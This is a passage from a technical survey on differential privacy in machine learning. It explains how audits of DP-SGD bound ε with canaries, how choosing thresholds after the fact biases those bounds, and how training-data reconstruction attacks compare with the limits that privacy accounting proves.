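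The μ formula gets this precision by assuming that the mechanism's trade-off curve is Gaussian, and it is valid only if that is true. Random batches make the curve non-Gaussian, so for full training runs Nasr and colleagues replace the Gaussian curve with one that a numerical accountant computes for the actual settings.

### What the attacker sees

An auditor also has to decide how much access to give the attacker. In the audit by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker planted records in the training data and saw only the final model. Ordinary poisoning attacks rely on records with large gradients, which clipping shrinks. Jagielski and colleagues instead planted a record along the direction in which the training data vary least, where even a short gradient stands out, and gave it the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They planted up to eight copies and divided the resulting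 bound by the number of copies, as group privacy requires.

For a small network trained on shopping records with a proved ε of 4, the attack gave a bound of 0.46, while a standard membership inference attack gave 0.04. The bound depended heavily on the network's starting weights. On clothing photographs with a proved ε of 8, it reached 1.90 when every run started from the same weights and at most 0.20 when the starting weights were most random. The networks' training accuracy was 96% to 98% in every setting. Random starting weights may add protection that privacy accounting leaves out, or they may only weaken this particular attack.

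Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker everything that the standard accounting of DP-SGD allows. The attacker sees every update and inserts a canary gradient, which equals the clipping limit $C$ at one weight and is zero elsewhere. At each step the attacker reads the noisy gradient at that weight. After rescaling, the reading is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a mean of 1 with the canary or 0 without it. The attacker gets a reading at every step, so one run with the canary and one without it are enough. The auditor computes a bound for a single step and then combines the steps as the standard accounting does.

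An audit of a CIFAR-10 network with 79% test accuracy and a proved ε of 8 used the trade-off curve to compute a lower bound on ε. The bound was 5.80 with Clopper–Pearson intervals and 7.09 with a Bayesian method. The (ε, δ) formula gave 3.63 from the same attack results. The results were similar for shopping records and images of random pixels, so the leakage to this attacker hardly depends on the data. On the larger network, the bound also stayed tight for ε below 10 when the attacker had to plant an image instead of a gradient but could still see every update.

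When the attacker planted one image at the start of training and saw only the finished network, the bound at ε = 8 fell to about 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and to zero on images of random pixels. The CIFAR-10 bound came from 1,000 models trained with the image and 1,000 trained without it. Nasr and colleagues also used this weaker attacker to test clipping without noise, and got bounds from 23 to 41, where the highest possible with that many models was 44. Clipping alone had noticeably weakened LiRA on average records, but it gives a blank or mislabelled image almost no protection.

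Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) showed in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that much of the gap between 1.6 and 8 came from a weak attack rather than from any protection gained by hiding the intermediate updates. DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting weights, so they let the attacker choose the worst ones. At a proved ε of 10, their lower bounds on ε reached 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 training records, and 6.48 and 4.96 on the full datasets. The auditor gets these weights by first training the network on separate data, which probably works because ordinary records then have small gradients and the canary's stands out. Many of the most accurate private classifiers also start from pre-trained weights, so this attacker is more realistic than it may sound.

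Cebere, Bellet and Papernot designed an audit for an attacker who sees only the model's initial and final weights but can still insert canary gradients. In the simplest case, the canary pushes one weight by $C$ (before the learning rate) in each of $T$ full-data steps, and no other record affects that weight. The canary moves the weight by $TC$ in total, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}\sigma C$. The ratio is $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, which is exactly the μ that the accountant computes for an attacker who sees every step, so hiding the intermediate models gives no protection against such a canary. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, repeated this audit on a small network trained for 250 steps on housing data, with 5,000 runs per audit, and got an ε of 7.11 where the proved ε was 8.

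A hospital can rule out some of these attackers. Modi and colleagues point out that if the trainer computes all the gradients and publishes no intermediate models, outsiders have only the final model and any records they managed to plant in the training data. In federated learning, participants see the updates and may be able to insert gradients, so the stronger audits describe a real risk there.

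### One training run with many canaries

Training a large network a thousand times is usually out of the question. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, get many trials out of a single run:

1. The auditor prepares $m$ canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The auditor trains once and gives every canary a score.
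3. The auditor guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

The difficulty is that all the canaries share one model, so the guesses are not independent. Treating the $m$ canaries as one large change to the data would multiply ε by $m$ and make the bound useless. Steinke and colleagues proved that independent coins avoid this. If the auditor makes $r$ guesses and training is (ε, δ)-private, the number of correct guesses $W$ satisfies

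$$\Pr[W \ge v] \le \Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Binomial}\!\left(r, \tfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right) \ge v\right] + \text{a small term in } \delta.$$

So no private algorithm lets the auditor do better than randomised response would with the same ε, apart from the δ term.

If 95 of 100 guesses are right, the audit shows with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.2, ignoring δ. If all 100 are right, the bound is 3.5. Showing that ε is at least 8 this way would take about 8,900 guesses without a mistake, which DP-SGD's Gaussian noise makes practically impossible. Steinke and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 network with a proved ε of 4, using an attacker who saw every update, and got a lower bound of 1.8. The canaries lowered the network's accuracy by less than 5%.

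Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri kept the same procedure but tested the number of correct guesses against the whole trade-off curve, which raised the bounds considerably. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats training as a noisy channel that transmits each coin flip as one bit, and uses this to work out when a single run can give a useful audit. *Detectability without Interference* (2026), a paper on canary design, scores canaries by their loss alone. Stronger attacks such as LiRA need shadow models, and training those would defeat the purpose of using one run.

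### Picking the threshold after seeing the scores

In the worked example, the (ε, δ) bound rises from 1.2 to 3.0 when the auditor switches to the strict threshold. A 95% confidence limit holds for a threshold chosen in advance. It does not hold if the auditor tries every threshold and reports the best bound, because the best threshold tends to be one where chance made the error counts unusually low.

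Dorseuil and colleagues measured how often this leads to a false result. They simulated a Gaussian mechanism with a known μ, attacked it with the best possible test and repeated the audit 10,000 times for each setting. A valid 95% bound may exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. When the true μ was 2 and the best threshold was chosen afterwards, the bound was too high in 1.8% of audits with 100 scores on each side, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. The error rate rose with the number of scores, probably because more scores offer more thresholds to choose from.

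The practice was common, and some auditors knew of the problem. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that such a bound is "technically not valid" but followed the convention. They also argued that, for a Gaussian mechanism, every threshold gives the same bound. This is true with unlimited observations, but with a finite number the auditor still picks a threshold that looks best partly by chance. One-run audits have the same weakness when the auditor tries several numbers of guesses and reports the best result.

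Dorseuil and colleagues compare several valid alternatives:

- The auditor fixes the threshold before seeing any scores. The choice may turn out to be a poor one.
- The auditor picks the threshold on one part of the scores and computes the bound on the rest, as Jagielski and colleagues did by training separate models for the choice. This wastes data.
- The auditor fixes a list of thresholds in advance and divides the allowed 5% among them.
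- The auditor uses a confidence limit that holds at every threshold at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality adds the same margin everywhere, 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 models. It does not apply to one-run audits, whose scores are not independent.
- The auditor splits the scores into five parts, picks a threshold on each part in turn, computes a bound from the other four parts at 99% confidence, and reports the largest of the five bounds.

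In the worked example, the fourth method lowers the bound obtained through μ from 7.1 to about 6.5, and the auditor may then choose any threshold.

Dorseuil and colleagues re-ran six published audits and computed each bound with both its original rule and the valid methods. The figures below are averages over 16 repetitions at 95% confidence (99% in the first row).

| Audit | What the attacker sees | ε = 1, original rule | ε = 1, best valid | ε = 8, original rule | ε = 8, best valid |
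|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Final model | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Every update | 0.54 | 0.04 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Steinke and colleagues | Every update, one run | 0.55 | 0.36 | 3.57 | 3.09 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Every update, one run | 0.70 | 0.47 | 5.18 | 4.39 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Final model, worst starting weights | 0.63 | 0.16 | 9.14 (at ε = 10) | 8.06 (at ε = 10) |
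| Cebere and colleagues | First and last weights | 0.72 | 0.49 | 7.11 | 6.60 |

For the five audits with an invalid rule, the bounds fell by 5% to 93% across the values of ε tested, with the largest falls at small ε. The audit by Jagielski and colleagues was already valid, and its bounds rose by 16% to 40% because the new methods make better use of the data. These figures come from re-runs, so the original rule does not always reproduce the published result. For the audit by Nasr and colleagues, the original rule gave a bound of 6.83 at ε = 8 in a re-run with a different network, while the comparable published bounds on real data were between 5.80 and 6.40.

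These reductions overstate the bias because the valid methods are too cautious. In the simulation, their bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, when 5% was allowed. However, the table shows whichever valid method did best in each row, and Dorseuil and colleagues warn that picking the best of several valid bounds is again selecting after the fact. They recommend the five-part method as a default, which gives 4.89 for the audit of Nasr and colleagues at ε = 8. The attacks remain valid, and the uncorrected numbers are still reasonable estimates of leakage, but the data do not support reporting 6.83 as a 95% bound.

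### Audits without a threshold

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, avoid the choice of threshold in one-run audits by using the canaries' scores directly. Each canary is a gradient that touches one weight of its own. Its score is the sum of the noisy gradients at that weight over all $T$ steps, divided by $\sqrt{T}$. If each canary enters a batch with probability $q$, and no ordinary record affects its weight, the scores of excluded and included canaries follow approximately

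$$\mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{T}\,qC,\ \sigma^2 C^2 + q(1-q)C^2\big).$$

With $C$ = 1 and the paper's values of 2,500 steps, $q$ = 0.082 and σ = 2.62, the two means are 4.1 apart and both standard deviations are about 2.6. The auditor estimates these four parameters from the canaries, constructs a 95% confidence region for them, and reports the smallest ε that any point in the region gives.

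On a CIFAR-10 network with a proved ε of 8 and 5,000 canaries, this method gave a bound of 6.65, compared with 4.70 for the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues and 3.33 for that of Steinke and colleagues. With 100 canaries, it gave a tighter bound than either earlier method did with nearly 2,500.

The bound depends on the scores being normally distributed. Agrawal and colleagues checked that the scores fit a normal distribution and that ordinary records had no visible effect on the canaries' weights. They also estimated that, in their settings, the error of the approximation was about a thousandth of the δ they used. Their headline results use a confidence region computed by resampling the scores, and its 95% level is exact only as the number of canaries grows without limit. They describe another region that is valid for any number of canaries under the normal model, but it gives smaller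 bounds on ε.

Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, audit the Rényi divergence between the outputs with and without a record, which Rényi accounting converts to ε only at the end. They estimate this divergence directly for an attacker who sees the final model and chooses the starting weights. For any function $g$ of the canary's loss, and any order α above 1,

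$$D_\alpha \ge \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{with}}\big[e^{(\alpha-1)g}\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{without}}\big[e^{\alpha g}\big].$$

A small neural network searches for the $g$ that maximizes the right-hand side, without using a threshold. Its data are 500 losses from models trained with the canary and 500 from models trained without it.

| CIFAR-10 | Proved Rényi divergence | Earlier method | Kim and colleagues |
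|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Order 1.25 | 6.25 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| Order 2 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Order 2 | 10.0 | 6.61 | 2.75 |

The earlier method is Annamalai and De Cristofaro's, converted to Rényi terms. The new method does clearly better at order 1.25 and at small divergences, but much worse at order 2 when the proved value is large. At a divergence of 10, it has to estimate an average of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, and most of that average comes from losses too rare to appear in a sample of 500.

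These results are estimates, not confidence bounds. The simplest bound that Kim and colleagues prove requires subtracting $\ln(1/\beta)/(\alpha-1)$ from the estimate at order $\alpha$ for a confidence of $1-\beta$. At 95% confidence, this term is 3.0 at order 2 and 12 at order 1.25, which is more than any of their estimates at those orders. On MNIST, with a proved divergence of 1.0, the estimates averaged 0.87 with a spread of 0.34, so some runs probably exceeded the proved value even though nothing was wrong with the training. A regulator therefore could not treat an estimate above the proved value as evidence of a violation.

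### Finding faulty implementations

The strongest conclusion an auditor can reach is that a stated guarantee is false. If a valid lower bound exceeds the claimed ε, either the claim is wrong or an event with a probability of at most 5% has occurred.

Nasr and colleagues tested this on deliberately broken versions of DP-SGD with a claimed ε of 1.27. In one, the code clipped the average gradient of the batch instead of each record's gradient, and the audit showed that ε was above 35. In another, the random number generator could produce only 100 different noise vectors, which the audit also caught. A similar mistake had appeared in the official DP-SGD example for JAX, a Google machine learning library. In a third, the noise was slightly too small. The audit detected the error when the true ε was 1.57, while older methods still missed it at 2.17.

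Agrawal and colleagues planted three errors in code that claimed ε = 8 and compared the one-run audits. An audit catches an error when its bound is above 8.

| Error | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as accounted for | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
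| Twice the accounted sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The oldest of the three methods passed all three faulty programs, including one whose true ε was 22. Passing a loose audit is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

Audits also don't check for some errors. In most of their experiments, Nasr and colleagues put the canary into every batch and audited a single step, so they would not notice if the code drew its batches incorrectly. An auditor who only wants to find errors can simplify the test further. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) audits one update at a time for four published variants of DP-SGD. It uses 10,000 trials per result and very small datasets, on which an auditor is more likely to detect the greatest leakage.

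### What a low bound leaves open

A valid lower bound on ε limits how far better accounting can reduce the proved ε, even when the bound is below the claimed value. If an auditor has shown ε ≥ 6.6 for an attacker who sees only the last weights, no correct proof can give ε = 3 for the same training procedure against the same attacker. Jagielski and colleagues drew this kind of conclusion in 2020. Better accounting had already reduced the proved ε of DP-SGD by a factor of more than 1,000, and their lower bounds were within a factor of about 10 of the reduced value, so another reduction of that size was impossible.

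The true ε may be well above the bound an audit gives. For networks with a proved ε of 8, the audits described here gave bounds from zero to about 7, depending on the attacker's access, the canary, the data, the starting weights, the number of models and the formula. Audits of Modi and colleagues' filtered DP-SGD gave bounds close to zero, although filtering leaves the proved ε unchanged. They note that almost all existing audits target DP-SGD itself, so a new training method may pass because nobody has yet worked out how to attack it. Jagielski and colleagues compare auditing with cryptanalysis, where years of failed attacks on a cipher give people some confidence in it but never prove it secure.

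A high bound on epsilon is weak evidence about how exposed an ordinary record is. The tightest audits insert a gradient that is nonzero for only one weight, which a real hospital stay is very unlikely to produce. These audits show that someone could be that exposed in the worst case, which the guarantee has to cover. Most patients are probably far less exposed, but auditing a canary can't measure how much less.

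## Reconstruction by an attacker who knows all but one record

In nearly all the attacks and audits so far, the attacker already has a record and tries only to learn whether the trainer used it. Often the secret is what the record contains. A woman may tell everyone that she was treated at a hospital and still want to keep her diagnosis private. To learn the diagnosis, an attacker has to reconstruct that part of her record. Most tests of reconstruction assume an informed adversary, who knows every training record except the target's.

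### What counts as a reconstruction

For images, the simplest score is pixel error, the average squared difference between the pixels of the reconstruction and those of the original, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An error of 0.01 means that a typical pixel is off by about a tenth of the range from black to white. Pixel error does not always match what a person would notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large error even though it looks the same, and a reconstructed photograph of a car can have a small error even though the licence plate is unreadable.

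Other scores are designed to be closer to what people see. Structural similarity compares small patches of the two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. LPIPS compares what a neural network computes from each image, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Balle and colleagues used LPIPS and pixel error, and also checked whether an accurate classifier gave the reconstruction and the original similar class probabilities. In their tests, a small pixel error implied similar probabilities, but the converse did not hold. When the attacker has to pick the right record from a list, the natural score is an exact match.

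All these scores need to be compared with what someone who never saw the model could achieve. An attacker who names a patient's sex correctly half the time has learned nothing, and anyone can draw a plausible handwritten seven. Balle and colleagues compare each reconstruction with the image closest to the target among all the attacker's other images. The average pixel error of that nearest neighbour is 0.0232 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 0.0291 for CIFAR-10 photographs. This baseline is demanding because a real attacker would not know which image was the nearest. A reconstruction that beats it contains something about the target that was not in the attacker's other data.

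### Reconstruction robustness

Balle and colleagues built the comparison with a blind guesser into a formal guarantee. It has three ingredients:

- The prior π is a probability distribution that describes what the attacker believes about the missing record before seeing the model.
- The error measure ℓ scores a guess against the truth, and η is the largest error that still counts as success.
- The probability γ is the limit on the attacker's chance of success.

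A training procedure $M$ is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every set $D_-$ of known records and every attack $R$,

$$\Pr_{Z \sim \pi,\ \theta \sim M(D_- \cup \{Z\})}\big[\ell(Z, R(\theta)) \le \eta\big] \le \gamma.$$

The trainer draws the missing record $Z$ from the prior, trains on it together with the known records, and gives the result θ to the attacker. The attacker must then produce an estimate within η of $Z$.

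The baseline κ is the success rate of the best single guess made without the model. If the prior is uniform over ten candidates and success requires an exact match, κ is 10%. Balle and colleagues proved that if training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the success rate γ of an attacker who sees the model is at most $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$.

When κ, the success probability of the best blind guess, is tiny, even a huge ε can make reconstruction very unlikely. Suppose the attacker knows only that the target is a vector of 784 numbers with length at most 1, and success means coming within a distance of 0.5. Then κ is $0.5^{784}$, or about 10⁻²³⁶, and even ε = 500 keeps the attacker's chance of success below 10⁻¹⁸. But real attackers always know more than this, and one who knows that the numbers are the pixels of a handwritten digit can make a far better blind guess.

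Balle and colleagues also proved a converse result. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the target down to two records and considers one of them 73% likely. If seeing the trained model never lets such an attacker guess correctly more than 73% of the time, whichever two records they are, then training is differentially private with ε = 1. Protecting against every possible prior therefore requires differential privacy, and using less noise requires assuming that the attacker's prior knowledge is limited.

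### Recovering an image from the weights

For simple models the attack is a short calculation. If a logistic regression is trained to its optimum without a weight penalty, the gradients of all the training records add up to zero. The attacker computes the gradients of the known records, and the missing record's gradient is minus their sum. That gradient is the record's features multiplied by the prediction error. The intercept acts as a feature that always equals 1, so its entry in the gradient is the prediction error, and dividing the other entries by it gives the features. If the missing gradient is −0.2 for the intercept and −13 for age, the patient's age is −13 / −0.2 = 65. The attack works whether or not the model overfits.

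Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to approximate one:

1. The attacker collects thousands of images similar to the target.
2. For each image, the attacker trains a copy of the classifier on the known records plus that one image, from the same starting weights as the real classifier.
3. The attacker trains a reconstructor network that takes a copy's weights as input and outputs the image that went into it.
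4. The attacker feeds the real classifier's weights to the reconstructor.

They tested this on 1,000 targets for each of two small classifiers, one trained on 10,000 digits and the other on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the average pixel error.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest other image | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Attack on the weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attack on the outputs only | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
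| Classifier with ReLU units, a common design | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker does not know the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

On CIFAR-10, the typical pixel was off by about 7% of the range, compared with 17% for the nearest neighbour, and many reconstructions clearly showed the right picture. The classifiers had hardly overfitted, with a gap between training and test accuracy below 1 point on MNIST and 5 points on CIFAR-10. A small gap therefore does not protect against this attacker.

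The attack requires a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructor needed 226 million weights to attack a classifier that had about 55,000 and was only about 40% accurate. Beating the nearest-neighbour baseline took about 8,000 copies of the classifier on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The attack also failed when the attacker did not know the starting weights, even with 5 million trained copies, 500 for each of 10,000 images.

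An attacker may well know the starting weights, for example because the trainer fine-tuned a public model. But the reconstructions were worse when the MNIST classifier had been trained on 10,000 other digits before the attacker got involved. Perhaps a nearly fully trained model depends less on each new record.

Balle and colleagues then trained the MNIST classifier privately, using full-batch gradient descent with clipping and noise. Even a large ε stopped the attack, with almost no loss of test accuracy. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. At small ε the reconstructor produced convincing images of the wrong digits, so a realistic image is not evidence of leakage unless it resembles the target.

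### An attacker who sees every update

The failure of one attack at a large ε could mean that the noise protects the record or that the attack is weak. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, showed that the attack's weakness explained much of the failure. They gave the attacker every noisy update, as the privacy accounting for DP-SGD assumes. The attacker subtracts the known records' gradients from each update, which leaves the target's gradient plus noise, and then searches for an image whose gradients match what is left at every step.

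At large ε, this attack's error was orders of magnitude lower than the reconstructor's. It began to work well between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. These values are still very large, but the attacker started out knowing only the label, the image size and the range of the pixel values.

Hayes and colleagues then gave the attacker a finite list of candidates, one of which is the target. Membership inference is close to the case with two candidates, and a longer list stands for an attacker who knows less. The attack has four steps:

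1. At each training step, the attacker subtracts the known records' clipped gradients from the noisy sum.
2. For each candidate, the attacker computes the clipped gradient it would have had at that step, and measures how well it lines up with the remainder (the inner product of the two).
3. The attacker adds up these scores over all the steps.
4. The attacker names the candidate with the highest total.

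After rescaling, each total has a standard deviation of 1. The true record's total has a mean of μ, the run's Gaussian privacy parameter, if every one of its gradients reaches the clipping limit. The total for a candidate whose gradients point in unrelated directions has a mean of zero.

When the attacker skipped step 1 and the training set held 128 other records, the attack did no better than guessing.

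### The limit for DP-SGD

The matching upper limit comes from the trade-off function $f$, the same curve that limits membership inference. Suppose the attacker runs the attack on a model trained without the target. That model contains nothing about the target, so the attack succeeds with probability at most κ. Adding the target to the training data can make an event of probability κ more likely, but only up to $1 - f(\kappa)$. The probability of reconstruction is therefore at most

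$$1 - f(\kappa).$$

The limit on the attacker's success is the highest TPR that the curve allows at an FPR of κ. Hayes and colleagues computed it for DP-SGD by simulation, including for random batches. If every step uses the full dataset, the curve is Gaussian and the limit is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \mu)$.

They tested the attack and the limit on a large image network pretrained on ImageNet. They retrained only its last layer, on 500 CIFAR-10 images for 100 full-batch steps with δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacker chose among ten candidates, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The last column is calculated from the Gaussian formula.

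| ε | Test accuracy | Limit on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 16% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 76% |
| 100 | 91.3% | practically 100% |
| No privacy | 93.9% | |

The attack came very close to the upper bound at all three values of ε, so neither the attack nor the bound can improve much in this setting. The older bound, which Balle and colleagues derived from Rényi accounting, rules out almost nothing at ε = 10 or 100. On MNIST the attack also stayed fairly close to the newer bound for lists of up to about 1,000 candidates and ε below 10. The gap widened as the list and ε grew, and also when the clipping threshold was so high that many gradients never reached it. Hayes and colleagues suspect that records whose gradients stay below the threshold really do leak less than the bound assumes.

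Two runs with the same ε can also expose a record to different degrees. Hayes and colleagues fixed ε at 4, the number of steps at 100 and the number of candidates at ten, and varied the chance that a record enters each batch. When that chance was 1%, the limit on the attack's success rate was about 20% and the actual rate was about 15%. When it was 99%, the limit was 35% and the actual rate was 32%. The results differ because the pair (ε, δ) fixes one part of the trade-off curve, while reconstruction with ten candidates depends on another part.

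### A worked example with a four-digit number

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car with a four-digit licence plate. The attacker knows everything in the photograph except the plate number, and all 10,000 numbers are equally likely, so κ = 0.0001. If the training run uses full batches with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, then μ = 1.67.

1. $\Phi^{-1}(0.0001)$ is −3.72.
2. Adding μ gives −2.05.
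3. $\Phi(-2.05)$ is 0.020.

No attacker can name the right number more than about 2% of the time. The list attack would succeed about 1.8% of the time, about 180 times the rate of blind guessing, if every candidate's gradient had a length equal to the clipping limit and all the gradients were at right angles to each other. Someone who knew only that ε = 8 would have to use the bound $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$, which allows a success rate of 30%.

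The same calculation for other lists, again with full batches and δ = 10⁻⁵, gives these limits:

| Candidates | Blind guess | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 61% | 82% | 95% | 98% |
| 10 | 10% | 16% | 36% | 65% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.26% | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 0.006% | 0.10% | 0.30% |

The ε = 8 column shows that a guarantee that hardly limits membership inference can still prevent reconstruction. Over a full-batch run, the updates reveal on average at most $\mu^2/(2\ln 2)$ bits about the target, which is 2 bits at ε = 8. Answering a yes/no question such as membership takes one bit, while identifying a four-digit plate number takes 13.3. At ε = 100, the updates could reveal up to about 80 bits, and the attacker would almost certainly recover the plate number.

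### Few candidates or a strong prior

The protection disappears once the attacker can shorten the list of candidates. If an attacker knows a patient's whole hospital record except for one yes/no diagnosis, only two candidates remain, and at ε = 8 the limit on the attacker's success rate is 95%. The same μ allows only 80% on a balanced membership test. The limit is higher here because two records can push the weights in opposite directions, which makes them easier to tell apart than the presence and absence of one record. The number of versions of a record that the attacker still considers plausible is therefore a better guide to safety than the number of pixels or features in it.

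In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) proved that the same expression, $1 - f(\kappa)$, also limits attribute inference and a form of re-identification for any procedure whose trade-off curve is known. Setting the noise from this limit required about 20% less noise than older methods at the same risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text classification task.

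They also applied it to the state-level results of the 2020 US Census, which have ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Going by the published ε alone, an attacker could gain more than 99 percentage points over blind guessing, for the baseline where the gain is greatest. The analysis of Balle and colleagues lowers this limit to 73 points, and the trade-off curve lowers it to 52.

For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, by contrast, Kulynych and colleagues report that the attacker gains almost nothing. But an attacker who always answers "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time, so even an attack that found every sick person would gain only 0.01 percentage points. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that the release hides the few people who have the disease.

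*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) criticises reconstruction robustness for two reasons. First, its baseline depends entirely on the single most likely guess, whatever the attacker is trying to find out. The paper's own bounds instead use the prior probability of the particular attempt. Second, reconstruction robustness limits only an average over all possible training outcomes, so an occasional run could still reveal the record even when the average is low.

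### Limits on the average error

A bound on the probability of a successful reconstruction needs a threshold for success, and for a face it is hard to say how close a likeness must be to cause harm. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, avoid the threshold by putting a lower bound on the average error of any reconstruction. They divide the attacker's typical error by the error of always guessing the average record. A ratio of 1 means that the model did not help the attacker.

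The method uses the noise multipliers and sampling rates to compute, before training starts, how many bits the run can reveal about a record. It also uses a sample to estimate, with a stated confidence, how much uncertainty about a record remains when the attacker knows the population exactly. Rate-distortion theory, which studies how accurately something can be described with a given number of bits, is then used to derive a minimum reconstruction error from these two quantities.

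On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, a classifier trained with ε = 16 reached 96.1% accuracy, one percentage point below its non-private counterpart. The ratio was at least 0.51 for pixel error and at least 0.59 for LPIPS. At ε = 8, the pixel ratio was at least 0.68 on each of four image datasets. These lower bounds are proved for an attacker who sees every update and knows every other record.

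A ratio of 0.51 is still a fairly weak guarantee. Its square is 0.26, so the limit does not rule out an attacker who recovers about three quarters of the variation between faces, which might be enough to recognise someone. The real risk is probably smaller, because the method counts all the bits leaked about the whole image against each part, and Bourne and Allison found that this accounts for most of the avoidable looseness in the limit. When they ran the list attack of Hayes and colleagues on a simple model, its average error stayed above the limit. However, the guarantee is an average over the population, so an attacker may reconstruct some people's photographs more accurately than the ratio suggests.

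### From a membership test to reconstruction

Anyone who can reconstruct a record can also test for membership, so a defence that stops membership inference also stops reconstruction. But an attacker who can test for membership cannot always reconstruct a record, as the licence plate example shows. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, prove that membership inference does make reconstruction possible when the attacker designs the data. Their attacker, unlike the informed adversary, starts without any of the training records.

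1. The attacker draws up a list of $n^2/\delta$ candidate records, where $n$ is the size of the training set and δ is here a small probability that the attack fails, not the privacy parameter.
2. The trainer picks $n$ records from the list at random and trains on them, by any method at all.
3. The attacker runs a membership test on every candidate and outputs those that it flags.

The list is long enough that the trainer rarely picks the same candidate twice. Suppose the test finds a share $q$ of the members and has an FPR on the order of $\delta^2/n^2$. Adding up the chances of error over the whole list (the union bound) shows that the output probably contains no false positives. On average, it contains about $qn$ real training records.

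With 1,000 training records and δ = 0.01, the list has 100 million candidates and the FPR has to be about 10⁻¹⁰. Using a test with that FPR and a TPR of 20%, the attacker would find about 200 training records, with an expected 0.01 false positives. If the same test had an FPR of 0.1%, which studies of membership inference often use as their strict standard, those 200 records would be mixed with about 100,000 false positives.

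Levi and Dagan also show how to search a much larger space of possible records. They group the records into a manageable number of categories, and the attacker uses the model's weights to build the one record in each category that is worth testing. They conclude that, for a standard linear learning problem, if a learner is accurate on every distribution and uses about as few records as accuracy requires, then on some distribution an attacker can recover a constant share of its training data. For $n$ training records, the proof needs at least on the order of $n^8$ features, which is roughly 10¹⁶ when $n$ is 100.

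None of this transfers directly to a hospital's data. The hospital does not draw its patients from a list that the attacker wrote. A Texas record has 6,170 yes/no features, so there are $2^{6170}$ possible records, far too many to test, and real records are not grouped into categories designed to make decoding easy. Membership tests on real classifiers also do not come close to an FPR of 10⁻¹⁰, and the experiments described earlier could not have measured a rate that low, since doing so would take tens of billions of non-members.

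Levi and Dagan note that their theorem is a worst-case statement and does not show that any particular model is vulnerable. They also prove that, once the learner has enough training data, the attack works only if the attacker can choose the distribution to suit the learner. For any distribution known in advance, they construct a learner that outputs the same answer whenever its data look as if they came from that distribution. This learner is still accurate on every distribution, but on the known one it reveals practically nothing about its records. However, it needs at least 100,000 times as many records as the theorem about the linear learning problem allows for the same accuracy.

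Differential privacy blocks this route at the values of ε that practitioners usually accept. The TPR can be at most $e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$, where δ is the second privacy parameter, so a test that finds 20% of the members at an FPR of 10⁻¹⁰ requires ε above 21.

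## Reconstruction by weaker attackers, and medical image classifiers

An attacker outside a hospital who wants to see a patient's scan normally has neither the other training records nor a list of candidate scans that includes the right one. Some researchers who work with medical images have concluded that almost any amount of noise would stop such an attacker.

Attackers can be weak in several separate ways:

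| Attacker | What they see | Can they change the training? | What they know about the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the update to a list | Every update | Yes | A list that contains the target, and all the other records |
| Has similar images | Some updates | Yes | What such images usually look like |
| Has no prior knowledge | Some updates | Yes | Only their size |
| Outsider | The finished model | No | Anything from nothing to a great deal |

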